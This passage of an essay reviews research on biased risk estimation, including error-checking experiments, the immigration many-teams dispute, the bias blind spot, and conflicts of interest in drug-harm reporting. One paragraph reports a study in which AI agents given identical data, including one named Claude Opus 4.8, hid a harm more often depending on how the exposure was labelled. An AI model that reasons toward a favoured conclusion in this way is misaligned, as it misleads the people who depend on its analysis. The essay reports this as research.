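Unlike general intelligence, a scientist's professional training includes courses on how to check results, and it may teach her to distrust the ones she expects. In *There must be an error here!*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) tested this on 1,036 applicants for research posts at the World Bank. Of these, 94% had a master's degree or were studying for one, and 86% had taken a course in econometrics, the statistics that economists use.

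The applicants first saw results from six trials of programmes that match lessons to what pupils already know. All six had improved learning modestly, by between 0.08 and 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread). When the applicants then guessed the effect of a similar programme, invented for the test, more than 87% gave a figure in the same range.

Next, the applicants received made-up data on this programme from two states and had to estimate its effect in one state and then in the other. The file recorded pupils' missing test scores as 99. A guide to the data explained this, but anyone who overlooked the explanation would treat 99 as a real score. The programme had no effect in either state, but Ferman and Finamor arranged the data so that this mistake would make it look helpful in one and harmful in the other. They randomly varied which state came first.

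| Group | First estimate if the 99s stay in | Second estimate if the 99s stay in | Correct estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | +0.15 (expected) | −0.16 (unexpected) | About zero |
| Treatment | −0.16 (unexpected) | +0.15 (expected) | About zero |

If people check every result with equal care, both groups should catch the mistake equally often on the first estimate. The main analysis covered the 788 applicants who had shown they could run the necessary statistics and had complete data. In the control group, 7.8% caught the mistake on the first estimate. The figure was about one percentage point higher in the treatment group, where the result looked wrong. This was the comparison Ferman and Finamor had registered in advance, but by itself it shows very little, because a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

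They then noticed a second comparison in their data, between the shares of each group that missed the mistake on the first estimate but caught it on the second. The share was 0.5% in the treatment group and 1.5 points higher in the control group, for whom the second result was the unexpected one. Combining the two comparisons gave a difference of 1.4 points, which is 18% of 7.8%. This is the basis for their headline claim that people are "almost 20% more likely" to detect an error that produces an unexpected result.

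The evidence is weaker than that headline suggests. If expectations made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still turn up about 5% of the time (p = 0.051). The registered plan allowed for a one-sided test, which gives p = 0.028, but the plan didn't include the second comparison. When Ferman and Finamor included applicants who hadn't shown that they could run the statistics, the difference fell to one point and the two-sided p-value rose to 0.12.

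The effect is also small in practice. More than 90% of people missed the mistake whichever result it gave them, so carelessness mattered far more than bias. Suppose 1,000 such analyses were done of a programme with no effect, and the mistake added 0.15 to half the estimates and subtracted 0.15 from the other half. If people caught 7.8% of the upward mistakes and 9.2% of the downward ones, about seven more upward mistakes would survive, and the average of all 1,000 estimates would be too high by only about 0.001. Researchers who spend months on a project presumably catch far more of their mistakes. If they caught 50% of the upward mistakes and 59% of the downward ones, the average would be too high by 0.007, still small next to a typical effect of 0.12.

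Better-trained applicants were no more even-handed. In the control group, 9.6% of those who scored above the median on the opening questions caught the mistake on the first estimate, compared with 3.9% of those who scored lower. But an unexpected result raised detection by about the same proportion among higher and lower scorers, roughly 14% and 15%. These figures are very imprecise, though they fit the pattern in Klaczynski's experiments, where ability improved people's criticism without making it fairer.

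This isn't motivated reasoning, because no applicant stood to gain if the invented programme worked, and they all wanted the right answer so they could get the job. The groups differed in whether the result matched what they had just learned to expect. Ferman and Finamor suspect that researchers are also slower to question results that help them, but their experiment didn't test that.

As with the saliva strips, checking a strange result with extra care is sensible, but it distorts the conclusion if the other results don't get the same care. Here the direction of the distortion depends on what the researcher expects, so one who expected danger would be left with false alarms rather than false reassurances.

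Ferman and Finamor cite a project that re-ran studies published after 2022 in leading economics and political science journals and found coding errors in a quarter of them.

### Seventy-one teams with the same data

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two experiments on how researchers judge other people's work. In one, from 1975, psychologists reviewed a paper on the well-being of student activists who had occupied a campus building. The paper had two versions, which differed only in whether the activists turned out better or worse off than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the paper higher when the activists were better off. In the other, from 2022, Norwegian researchers thought more highly of a study's design when its conclusion suited left-liberal politics, although the design was the same in every version.

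Those experiments are good evidence that training doesn't make people neutral readers, because only the conclusion varied. Borjas and Breznau examined whether opinions also affect the results researchers produce. They drew on an earlier project in which 158 researchers in 71 teams were given the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as pensions and health care. Before starting, each researcher said whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed.

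Every team first reproduced a published study that had found no effect, then extended it as it thought best. Together the teams produced 1,253 statistical models, and the results varied widely. In the lowest tenth of results, a rise of one percentage point in immigrants' share of the population cut support for social programmes by about seven points or more. In the highest tenth, it raised support by about five points or more.

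Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and nine as anti-immigration. On average, the pro-immigration teams found that immigration raised support by 1.4 points, while the moderate teams found that it lowered support by 0.8 points and the anti-immigration teams found that it lowered support by 1.9 points. The gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams was 3.3 points. It grew to 8.5 points and became statistically significant after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, size, skill and experience.

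Five decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the adjusted gap, such as whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants already in a country or by the number arriving each year. No single decision mattered much, but some combinations gave strongly negative or strongly positive results. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive.

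The original project, whose leaders included Breznau, had concluded that the researchers' characteristics didn't explain their results. Borjas and Breznau say it went wrong by adjusting for the teams' choices of method. If opinions affect results through those choices, comparing only teams that made the same choices will hide the effect. Similarly, a study that compared smokers only with non-smokers whose lungs were equally damaged would miss much of the harm of smoking.

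Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reran the analysis and got the same numbers, but they argue that the result depends on a coding error. The way Borjas and Breznau coded the variables effectively removed four teams that didn't fit the pattern and had contributed 80 of the data points. With those teams restored, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. Auspurg and Brüderl also object that Borjas and Breznau measured the outcome and weighted the models differently from the original project. Returning to the original approach also made the effect disappear.

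A blog post called *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains how the four teams dropped out. The adjustment for discipline compares each team with others from a similar academic background, so a team that is alone in its category has nothing to be compared with. Its results stay in the data file but can't affect the estimate. The post also quotes Auspurg and Brüderl's complaint that the link between opinions and results is close to zero until one adjusts for discipline. Such a pattern can be real, but it is rare, and they say it often means there is a problem with the statistical model unless there is a good reason to expect it.

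Borjas and Breznau said they adjusted for discipline because it may influence both a researcher's politics and her methods, so leaving it out could distort the comparison. That is a fair reason, but it doesn't explain why discipline would have hidden the effect of ideology rather than exaggerated it.

Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error is "simply false". They say their critics presented no new evidence that would require changing the conclusions, and that the original paper had already admitted its limits, including the small sample. In a preprint of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) also point out that Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found every one unreliable. They take this as a sign that the critics may be biased themselves.

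The last argument is weak because people who check studies for a living may choose ones that already look doubtful, and a poor record elsewhere wouldn't show whether the four teams belong in this analysis. It counts more in Borjas and Breznau's favour that they had tried other ways of grouping the disciplines and reported similar results. They ran 883 versions of their analysis and found an effect of ideology in 88% of them, using a lenient threshold for significance (p below 0.10). Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions and found a significant positive effect in only three. Both counts depend on which versions the researchers thought worth running, so neither can settle the matter.

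In *The new rule in economics*, the statistician Andrew Gelman noticed that the reply marked results as significant at an even more lenient threshold of 0.20. He would rather the two had simply said their data were noisy. But he also thinks an uncertain estimate can be some evidence about the direction of an effect, provided nobody has picked it out from many others. The two sides disagree about whether that condition holds here.

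Even if the effect is real, its cause would be hard to establish. The researchers' opinions were not randomly assigned, and with only nine anti-immigration teams, a few unusual ones could change the result. It also isn't obvious which answer a pro-immigration researcher would prefer. One reader of the blog post remarked that some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might weaken support for social programmes.

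For now, the study is weak evidence that opinions affect results, but the range of answers is much harder to dispute. Trained people with the same data and question reached opposite conclusions, so an analyst with a strong opinion has plenty of freedom to reach the answer she expects. Someone estimating the harm from a new method usually has even more freedom, because she also has to choose the data.

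### How well people see their own bias

People tend to see bias more readily in others than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. It can keep an author from correcting for her own bias or asking someone else to check her work. Mandel and colleagues found the blind spot in two experiments with 1,057 people and 18 kinds of bias. Participants read a short description of each bias and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they and the average person in the survey showed it. In the first experiment, they rated themselves 4.20 on average and others 4.73. For confirmation bias, the figures were 4.16 and 4.80.

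In both experiments, people with higher cognitive ability had slightly larger blind spots. The correlation was 0.20, so ability accounted for only about 4% of the variation in blind spot size. A 2012 study by West and colleagues had found a similar link, but a 2015 study had not.

In the second experiment, Mandel and colleagues measured six of the biases directly to test whether more able people see themselves as less biased because they are. More able people were less prone to some of the biases, as described above. But people who thought themselves unusually free of a bias were generally no less prone to it. The only exception was the halo effect, in which one good quality improves a person's whole impression of someone.

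The blind spot may also be partly a product of how psychologists measure it. Participants read descriptions which say that people in general show the bias. A participant who believes this will naturally give the average person a high score, but she learns nothing definite about herself. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated other people above the middle of the scale, while only half rated themselves above it. Self-ratings also varied more than ratings of others, as one would expect if the description had guided only the ratings of others. Mandel and colleagues found more support for this explanation than for the two others they tested. Still, they cite surveys in which forensic experts saw bias as a problem for their colleagues and much less of one for themselves.

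Researchers rate their own conduct generously too. Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024), in *Bounded research ethicality*, surveyed 11,050 researchers in Sweden, who on average said they followed good research practice better than others in their field, and that their field followed it better than other fields did. The pattern appeared in every academic field and was strongest in medicine.

If the respondents were typical of their fields, they can't have been better than their colleagues on average. They may not have been typical, since conscientious researchers are probably more willing to answer a survey about research practice. That might explain some of the gap within fields, but it doesn't explain well why researchers in every field rated their own field above the rest.

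Neither the blind-spot experiments nor the Swedish survey measured how well people judge risk. In the experiments, people rated their own general tendencies, and someone can overrate her objectivity and still be right about the chance of fraud. In the survey, researchers rated how well they followed good practice, and a researcher can follow it faultlessly while misjudging what strangers will do with her method. These results are more relevant to whether an author will think she needs a second opinion.

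## Other reasons an expert may give a low estimate of risk

The researcher with the writing-style method might put the chance of large-scale fraud at 1.5% for reasons that have nothing to do with bias. She may have started from a low prior, or she may know about a safeguard unknown to outsiders. She may have chosen this work because she already thought it was safe. She may know too little about crime to think of the worst cases, or she may expect fraud and prefer not to say so. Her figure would be the same in every case, but we would expect her to act differently afterwards depending on which explanation is true.

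### A low prior or a discount

Suppose new evidence of harm has a likelihood ratio of 4. By Bayes' rule, someone who started at 1% should now be at about 4%, and someone who started at 20% should be at 50%. The gap between them has grown from 19 percentage points to 46, even though neither is biased. Suppose a third person also started at 1% but found the evidence unwelcome and treated it as if the ratio were 1.5.

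| Person | Estimate before | Ratio used | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low prior, full weight | 1% | 4 | 3.9% |
| High prior, full weight | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| Low prior, discounted evidence | 1% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Very low prior, full weight | 0.38% | 4 | 1.5% |

An observer who sees only the final estimates can't tell the last two people apart. It would also be hard to argue that a prior of 0.38% was unreasonable when 1% was fine.

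Asking people for their estimates before they see the evidence helps only partly. If a researcher moves from 1% to 1.5%, an observer can work out that she used a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, but that may be all the evidence deserved. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that even with both estimates, nobody can tell whether a person followed Bayes' rule without knowing the true likelihoods. People seldom agree on the ratio for real evidence about harm.

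The wish may also have done its work before anyone asked. Thaler (2020), in *Do People Engage in Motivated Reasoning...*, models a wish as if it were an extra piece of evidence with its own likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × ratio for the evidence × ratio for the wish

If the wish has a ratio of 0.375, the third person's odds are 1/99 × 4 × 0.375, or about 1.5%. Since the order of multiplication doesn't matter, we could apply the 0.375 to the prior instead. That lowers the prior from 1% to 0.38% and makes the third person's calculation the same as the fourth's. Druckman and McGrath described this difficulty in 2019 as a problem of observational equivalence. The political scientist Andrew Little has since formalized it, and the paper with Nunnari builds on his work.

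The two people's estimates will stay the same as more evidence arrives if the third person's wish biased only one judgement, but they will soon diverge if that person discounts each new result. After three more independent results with a likelihood ratio of 4, the honest person with the very low prior would have an estimate of 49%, while the person who discounts would still be below 5%. A critic could therefore learn something from how an author responds to a run of bad news, provided everyone agrees how strong that evidence is.

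### Doubting the source

Even an agreed ratio wouldn't settle the matter. As the earlier example of a possibly faulty study showed, a fair reader has reason to trust a study less when its result is surprising. That can also give the reader less trust in the source's next report. Suppose a laboratory tests text tools for misuse, and the researcher and a colleague both think there is an 80% chance that its tests are sound and a 20% chance that they are no better than a coin toss. The laboratory then reports that an older tool is dangerous. Before the report, the researcher thought there was a 1% chance that the tool was dangerous, and her colleague thought there was a 20% chance.

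By the same calculation as in that example, the researcher's trust in the laboratory should fall from 80% to about 7%, and her colleague's to 62%. If the laboratory then reports that the writing-style method is dangerous, the report has a likelihood ratio of about 4.2 for the colleague and only 1.2 for the researcher. The warning worries her colleague but barely changes her own estimate of the risk, and her wishes play no part in this difference.

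But if she thinks the laboratory's findings are little more reliable than chance, reassuring ones should hardly change her mind either. If she dismisses its warning and then cites its reassuring finding about her next project, distrust of the laboratory can't be the whole explanation.

The researcher's distrust of the laboratory may itself come from wanting a particular answer. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (Little, 2019) describes people who want to be right about everything but want particular answers on only a few questions. To reach those answers and keep their beliefs consistent, they distort other beliefs about which they have no preference. For example, someone who likes a politician reads that she has abused her office and concludes that the newspaper is biased, despite having no feelings about the newspaper itself. Similarly, the researcher may have nothing against the laboratory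 until it threatens her project.

When the beliefs follow a normal distribution, Little's model gives a simple formula for how far the conclusion strays from the honest one:

distortion = strength of the wish × variance of the honest belief

Here the strength of a wish is how much more the person would like a slightly different conclusion. If that strength stays the same and the uncertainty (measured as a standard deviation) doubles, the distortion quadruples. Wishes should therefore distort estimates most where evidence is weakest, as it usually is for future harms. But priors also have the most influence when evidence is weak, so either wishes or low priors could explain low estimates in such cases.

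Some critics think the Bayesian defence is too easy, since one can nearly always find a prior or a doubt that makes a person look rational. *Response to Ben Tappin and Stephen Gadsby* (2019) argues that Bayesian models can fit any data if one adjusts their parameters, so the useful question is what evidence should lower our confidence in them. Tappin and Gadsby, who defend the idea that human beliefs roughly follow Bayes' rule, accept that genuine motivated reasoning would be such evidence.

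Jettinghoff (2025), in *Believe What You Will*, replies that people promote weak evidence, such as anecdotes, when it suits them, as well as criticising evidence they dislike. A strong prior is a reason to scrutinise a surprising study, but it does little to justify treating one satisfied user's story as proof that a method is safe.

What counts as rational is also disputed, and experiments cannot settle the question because they can show whether people follow Bayes' rule but not whether they should. Hutmacher and colleagues describe one camp that thinks it reasonable to look harder for flaws in conclusions one has grounds to doubt, and another that thinks a study's quality has nothing to do with whether one likes its conclusion. They add that past evidence is a poor standard if people chose which sources to trust.

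### What insiders know, and who becomes one

An insider's estimate may be lower because she knows more. Suppose the researcher has found that her method leaves a pattern in every email, and that ordinary spam filters catch it nine times out of ten. An outsider who puts the chance of fraud at 10% might lower it to 3% on hearing this. If this explanation is right, well-informed outsiders should move towards her estimate when she shares what she knows. If they check the filter and stay at 10%, her knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference.

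Inside knowledge can also raise an expert's estimate of risk, for example if she discovers that a system's safety filters miss everything. If outsiders' estimates are accurate on average, learning more will lower some estimates and raise others, and the average across many projects should stay the same. So if insiders consistently give lower estimates than outsiders, their extra knowledge can explain the pattern only if outsiders tend to overestimate the risk. That may well be true of a frightening new technology, but it would need evidence.

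Self-selection can make insiders' estimates of risk lower than outsiders', even if insiders have no special knowledge and never change their minds. Imagine 1,000 students who could go into research on text tools. Half of them think the risk of serious harm is 2% and half think it is 20%, so the average is 11%. Suppose 80% of the first group but only 20% of the second are willing to do the work. The field then has 400 people who say 2% and 100 who say 20%, with an average of 5.6%. The average among the 500 who stayed out is 16.4%.

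If the true risk is 11%, the field as a whole underestimates it by about half, even though every member made an honest guess before joining, because the people whose guesses happened to be too low were the most likely to apply. This is a bias in the sense of a systematic error, but the error comes from who does the estimating. Researchers could look for it by asking people for their estimates before they join, and by finding those who turned the work down or left.

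Narrow expertise mostly lowers an estimate of risk by causing the expert to overlook some harms. A researcher may be right that her work has a 10% chance of leading to fraud, yet never think of forged evidence in court or of someone impersonating an ex-partner. If each of those has a 5% chance and the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 19%, nearly double her figure. A colleague with the same training and no stake in the work would probably overlook the same harms. A researcher who just hadn't thought of them would raise her estimate when shown the full list, while one who wanted the risk to be low would find reasons to call the added harms unlikely too.

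An expert who is keeping quiet privately estimates a higher risk than she publishes. Her behaviour may show this, for example if she warns her parents about suspicious emails while her paper calls the risk remote. She might also give her private estimate if asked anonymously. Paying for accuracy is another possible test. Little mentions survey experiments in which supporters of rival parties disagreed less about political facts when they were paid for correct answers, perhaps because some had been saying things they didn't quite believe. However, their answers didn't become much more accurate, and Little suggests that the money may have changed how they thought as well as what they said.

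### Giving people a side at random

The best way to find out whether a stake changes people's judgement is to assign stakes at random. The groups will then have the same priors, knowledge and training on average, and nobody will have chosen their own group, so any later difference in their judgements must come from the assignment. Islam assigned café vouchers this way, and other experimenters have assigned people a side to argue.

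Little and Nunnari report that people's beliefs tend to move towards the side they have to argue for, often by a lot. The research they reviewed includes a 1995 study of bargainers by Linda Babcock and colleagues and a 2022 study of debaters by Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele. The shift alone doesn't show that people misread any evidence. They might have persuaded themselves while thinking up arguments, or told the experimenter what they thought was expected.

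Babcock and colleagues varied when people learned their side, and found that it had more influence on those who learned it before reading the evidence than on those who learned it afterwards. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which people receive information doesn't affect their final beliefs, so knowing their side probably affected how they interpreted the evidence.

Little and Nunnari repeated the test with real American ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. Each participant read a basic description of a proposition, said how they would vote, saw four pieces of information and then argued for or against the proposition. Some learned their side before seeing the information, and others learned it afterwards.

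| When participants learned their side | How much likelier those arguing "for" were to say they would vote for it than those arguing "against" |
|---|---|
| After the information | About 7% |
| Before the information | Nearly 12% |

The first figure shows that having to argue a case shifts people's views even when they have read everything with an open mind. The increase to nearly 12% suggests that motivated reading also plays a part. When participants stated their views after each piece of information, those who already knew they would argue "for" drifted upwards as they read. This accounted for about half of the order effect. They were also slightly more likely to remember facts that helped their case, but that difference could have been due to chance.

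By contrast, participants in another study in the same paper did not have to argue. They learned which party's politicians tended to support a proposition, either before or after reading reasons for or against it. An endorsement from their own party had more than twice as much influence on their intended vote as a reason in favour, and they found reasons more persuasive when these agreed with the endorsement. The order made no difference, which suggests that participants treated their party's view as information, although psychologists have often taken such results as signs of motivated reasoning.

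Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, warned that in many experiments the treatment meant to create a motive also changes other things that affect reasoning. For example, telling a voter that her party backs a policy gives her a reason to like it as well as a wish to like it.

These results are some of the best evidence that a stake can distort judgement when priors are equal, but they concern ordinary people deciding how to vote. None of the participants was an expert or had to estimate the harm from something they had made. Pace and colleagues also found no similar order effect in a 2025 study of people deciding what to consume.

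If the results do carry over, they are not reassuring about authors. Like someone who learned her side before seeing the evidence, an author was committed to the project before most of the evidence about harm came in. Her paper is also partly an argument for its own publication. Little and Nunnari speculate that in politics the people most prone to motivated reasoning may be those who spend their time arguing, such as activists and politicians, rather than voters.

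### Testing people who already have a stake

Researchers can't randomly assign people to careers, so they need other ways to study people who already have a stake. *The Fake News Effect* (2020), another paper by Thaler, offers one of the neatest. Suppose we ask the developer of a text tool for a number of fraud cases that she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low, and she says 200. We then show her the message "more than 200" from a source that is either honest or lying.

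By her own estimate, an honest source and a lying one each had a 50% chance of sending that message, so it gives her no information about whether the source is honest. The same is true of "fewer than 200". If she trusts the source more when it says "fewer", a low prior can't explain it, because the question was built around her prior. The paper shows that the design also rules out some other errors as explanations, including a general tendency to confirm existing beliefs. In practice, people do tend to trust messages more when they support what they want to believe.

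Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, compared what people believed after receiving a fact relevant to their political views with what others said they would believe if the same fact were true. People have less reason to resist a hypothetical, because it doesn't threaten them. Participants changed their beliefs less in response to the real fact, especially when it was unfavourable to their views. An equivalent experiment with experts would ask half of them how a bad test result would change their risk estimate, and give the other half the result.

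Records of how someone reached an answer can also help. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, used such records to study AI agents that analyse data on their own. Yang gave four agents made-up health data and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang labelled the exposure "alcohol" in some runs and "COVID-19 vaccination" in others, but kept the numbers identical. All four agents had earlier rated alcohol as the more likely cause.

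In these records, the exposure was harmful, but an agent could hide much of the harm by mistakenly adjusting for doctor's visits and medication that came after the exposure. One agent, Claude Opus 4.8, based its final answer on this adjustment in 66% of the vaccine runs and 6% of the alcohol runs. To check whether the adjustment might have seemed more appropriate for vaccines, Yang also made a set of records in which the exposure was harmless and the same mistake made it look harmful. If a belief about vaccines explained the choice, the choice should have stayed the same. But Claude Opus 4.8 no longer used the adjustment for either label, and two other agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2, now used it only for alcohol. The fourth, GPT-5.6 Sol, never based an answer on it.

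Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, but myside bias is a closer match because the agents had no obvious stake in the answer. The method would work on human analysts if they logged every analysis they ran. The log would show whether they stopped at the first reassuring result but kept going after an alarming one, which can't be seen from the final figure.

### Signs that favour each explanation

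Several of these explanations can apply to the same expert, so a sign in the table makes one explanation more likely but does not rule out the others.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | People given a larger stake at random make lower estimates | People given opposite stakes at random agree |
| Myside bias | She discounts surprising evidence even when she has nothing to gain | She checks expected and surprising results equally hard |
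| Low prior | She moves by the full ratio, whether the news is good or bad | She moves further for good news than for equally strong bad news |
| Doubt about the source | She ignores the source's good news too | She quotes the source when it suits her |
| Better knowledge of safeguards | Outsiders lower their estimates when she explains | Outsiders check the safeguard and don't move |
| Self-selection | Her estimate was low before she joined, and those who declined gave higher ones | Estimates fall after people join |
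| Narrow expertise | Harms are missing from her list, and from those of colleagues with no stake | A fuller list hardly changes her total |
| Deliberate silence | Her private estimate is higher than her published one | Her anonymous answers match the paper |

A remedy that suits one of these explanations can be useless or harmful if another is right. If the researcher's estimate is low because she knows about the spam filter, giving the job to an outsider who doesn't will make the estimate worse. She should publish what she knows instead. If she has a low prior, more evidence should change it, but a lecture on bias won't. If she distrusts a particular laboratory, she and her critics could agree on a different one before anyone runs the next test.

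Improving how individuals reason can't correct for self-selection, because no one has reasoned badly. The field would need estimates from people who chose not to join it. If the problem is narrow expertise, consulting a fraud investigator or a lawyer would help, whereas another machine-learning researcher might have the same gaps even with no stake in the project. An author who deliberately leaves out a risk already knows she should include it, and will keep leaving it out as long as disclosing it could prevent the paper from being published.

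## How authors with a stake report harms in medicine and other fields

Medicine has decades of records of who paid for studies, what the studies found and what their authors concluded. Researchers can use these records to check whether authors with a stake describe harm differently from authors without one, and sometimes to find the step at which the difference arises. They can't repeat the experiments that gave people a side to argue, because nobody assigns doctors to drug companies at random.

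Suppose a company's drug causes heart attacks in some patients. A paper by the company's scientists could still look reassuring for any of four reasons. They might have tested the drug only on people with healthy hearts (design), asked patients how they felt without examining their hearts (measurement), recorded the heart attacks but left them out of the paper (selective publication), or reported them but called them unrelated to the drug (interpretation).

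### Two arguments about drug safety

In 1995 researchers reported that patients taking calcium-channel blockers, a group of drugs for high blood pressure and chest pain, had more heart attacks than patients taking older drugs. For *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists* (1998), Stelfox and colleagues collected the articles doctors wrote about the controversy over the next year and a half. They classed each article as supportive of the drugs, neutral or critical, and asked the authors about their financial ties to drug makers.

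| Author's position | Ties to a maker of calcium-channel blockers | Ties to any drug maker |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 96% | 100% |
| Neutral | 60% | 67% |
| Critical | 37% | 43% |

Among the critics, 37% had ties to a maker of calcium-channel blockers, and only about another 6% had ties solely to other drug makers. This makes it less likely that the critics were working for makers of competing drugs.

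The 96% is the share of supporters who had ties. The share of authors with ties who were supportive also depends on the size of each group. If the three groups had been the same size, only about half of the authors with ties would have been supportive, and about a fifth critical.

All these authors could read the same published studies, so the difference probably came from how they interpreted them. *Association Between Conflicts of Interest and Authors' Positions on Harms of Varenicline* (Fabbri, Nejstgaard and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern for a drug that helps people stop smoking. The researchers read 221 opinion pieces and reviews, 131 of which discussed whether the drug caused psychiatric problems. Authors played down this risk in 67% of the articles that disclosed industry ties or funding, 22% of those that declared none and 15% of those with no disclosure statement. For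 heart problems, the figures were 73%, 41% and 39%. Nearly all the ties were to Pfizer, which makes varenicline.

In the psychiatric result, authors with ties played down the risk about three and a half times as often as all the other authors together, which is a large difference. Fabbri and colleagues give this result as an odds ratio of 8.5, which can be misread as meaning eight times as likely.

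Neither study shows that the authors with ties were wrong. By 2000 the evidence on calcium-channel blockers was much better, and Richards (2000), in *The Safety of Calcium Antagonists*, concluded that the longer-acting ones did not appear to raise the risk of heart attacks in people with high blood pressure. The early alarm may have arisen partly because doctors gave the short-acting versions to patients who were already more likely to have heart disease. But Richards advised against using some short-acting versions on their own in patients with diseased coronary arteries. The evidence on people with diabetes was still unclear. In one trial, 25 patients on a calcium-channel blocker had heart attacks, compared with five on another drug, but nobody could tell whether the first drug was harmful or the second protective.

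U.S. Pharmacist's *Debating CCBs Versus Other Antihypertensive Drug Classes* describes a later meta-analysis of 153,849 participants, which found no difference in deaths between calcium channel blockers and other first-choice drugs for high blood pressure. So authors who defended the longer-acting calcium channel blockers in 1996 were largely right, whether or not they had taken consulting fees.

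Varenicline is a similar case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added its strongest type of warning about psychiatric effects in 2009 and removed it in 2016, after a large trial suggested that the risk was lower than suspected. The manufacturers ran that trial at the FDA's request, and some people at an expert hearing objected that it was too small to detect differences in rare, serious harms. About half of the authors who declared no ties and discussed psychiatric effects had called them an important danger. If the FDA was right to remove the warning, those authors had overestimated the risk. The gap between authors with and without ties is evidence that at least one group was biased or badly informed, but it doesn't show which.

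### Harms missing from published papers

Opinion pieces depend on trial reports, which often leave out harms. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 comparisons of published and unpublished evidence on adverse events. An adverse event is any harm to a patient during or after treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. The unpublished evidence included entries in trial registries and the detailed reports that companies write for regulators.

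The most useful comparisons matched a journal article with an unpublished account of the same trial. A median of 46% of the published versions gave information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished ones. All eleven studies that compared the number of events found more in the unpublished versions. Someone who read only the journal articles would have missed between 43% and 100% of the events, with a median of 64%. In one study, the published papers omitted or did not fully describe two-thirds of the types of harm in the unpublished documents.

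Both documents describe the same trial, so its design and measurements can't explain the gap. The harms were recorded but left out of the journal article, which suggests selective publication.

The missing events often made little difference to estimates of relative risk. Golder and colleagues found 20 meta-analyses that compared risk estimates with and without unpublished data. Adding the unpublished data made 15 of the estimates more precise but usually didn't markedly change their direction or statistical significance. Three increases in risk became statistically significant, and one ceased to be significant.

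An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose 60 in every 1,000 patients on a drug have a bad reaction, compared with 30 in 1,000 on a placebo. If the authors omit two-thirds of the reactions in both groups, they will report 20 and 10. The drug still appears to double the risk, but the reported number of extra reactions falls from 30 per 1,000 patients to 10. A patient deciding whether to take the drug would be badly misled, even though the relative risk is correct.

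Golder and colleagues didn't compare authors who had a stake with authors who had none, so their figures can't show that having a stake makes authors leave out harms. They also couldn't establish why the versions differed, and the reasons could include carelessness, changes during peer review and deliberate omission. Studies that find big discrepancies may also be easier to publish, which would exaggerate the gap.

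In some cases the company had more complete data on harms than the published papers reported. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites a review which found that published papers on a bone-growth protein used in spinal surgery substantially underestimated its adverse events compared with individual patients' data or the industry's internal reports.

### Results and conclusions in sponsored studies

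Finding out whether a stake makes a difference requires comparing studies with and without a commercial sponsor. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, updated in 2017, combines 75 papers that made this comparison for drugs and medical devices. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the listed feature was more common in industry-sponsored studies.

| What the papers compared | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Number of papers |
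|---|---|---|---|
| Results on benefit favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harm favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results and conclusions agree | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

The evidence on benefit is fairly strong. If 50 in 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. The evidence on harm is very weak. The estimated ratio of favourable results in sponsored studies to those in independent studies is higher for harm than for benefit, but it rests on only four papers. Sponsored studies could be anywhere from a third less likely to almost three times as likely to report a favourable result on harm. Cochrane describes the harm results of sponsored and independent studies as "similar", but the data are also compatible with a large difference.

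The third row covers authors' overall verdicts on a product, so it doesn't fill this gap. An author can reach a favourable verdict by exaggerating the benefits while describing the harms accurately, so the review doesn't show whether sponsored authors draw rosier conclusions about harm in particular. The studies of calcium-channel blockers and varenicline address that question more directly.

The last row is the review's best evidence that interpretation differs between sponsored and independent studies. If results and conclusions agreed in 90% of independent studies, they would agree in only about 75% of sponsored ones. Trial design can't easily explain this gap, because the authors already had the results when they wrote the conclusions. The ratio doesn't show whether the mismatches favoured the sponsor, but the other rows suggest that many did.

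Interpretation can't be the whole explanation, however, because the results on benefit differed too. Sponsored trials did as well as the others on the usual checks of quality, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. They also had no greater risk of selective reporting, which counts against the idea that sponsors alone are to blame for unreported harms. But a company could pass those checks and still test its drug against a weak competitor. It could also pay only for trials of drugs that already looked promising, in which case sponsored drugs would do better because they were better drugs.

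One way to deal with that problem is to compare trials of the same treatment for the same condition. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight such studies, which covered 2,725 trials in total. Overall, commercially funded trials exaggerated treatment effects by about 5%, which could easily have been chance. The analysis didn't look at harms separately.

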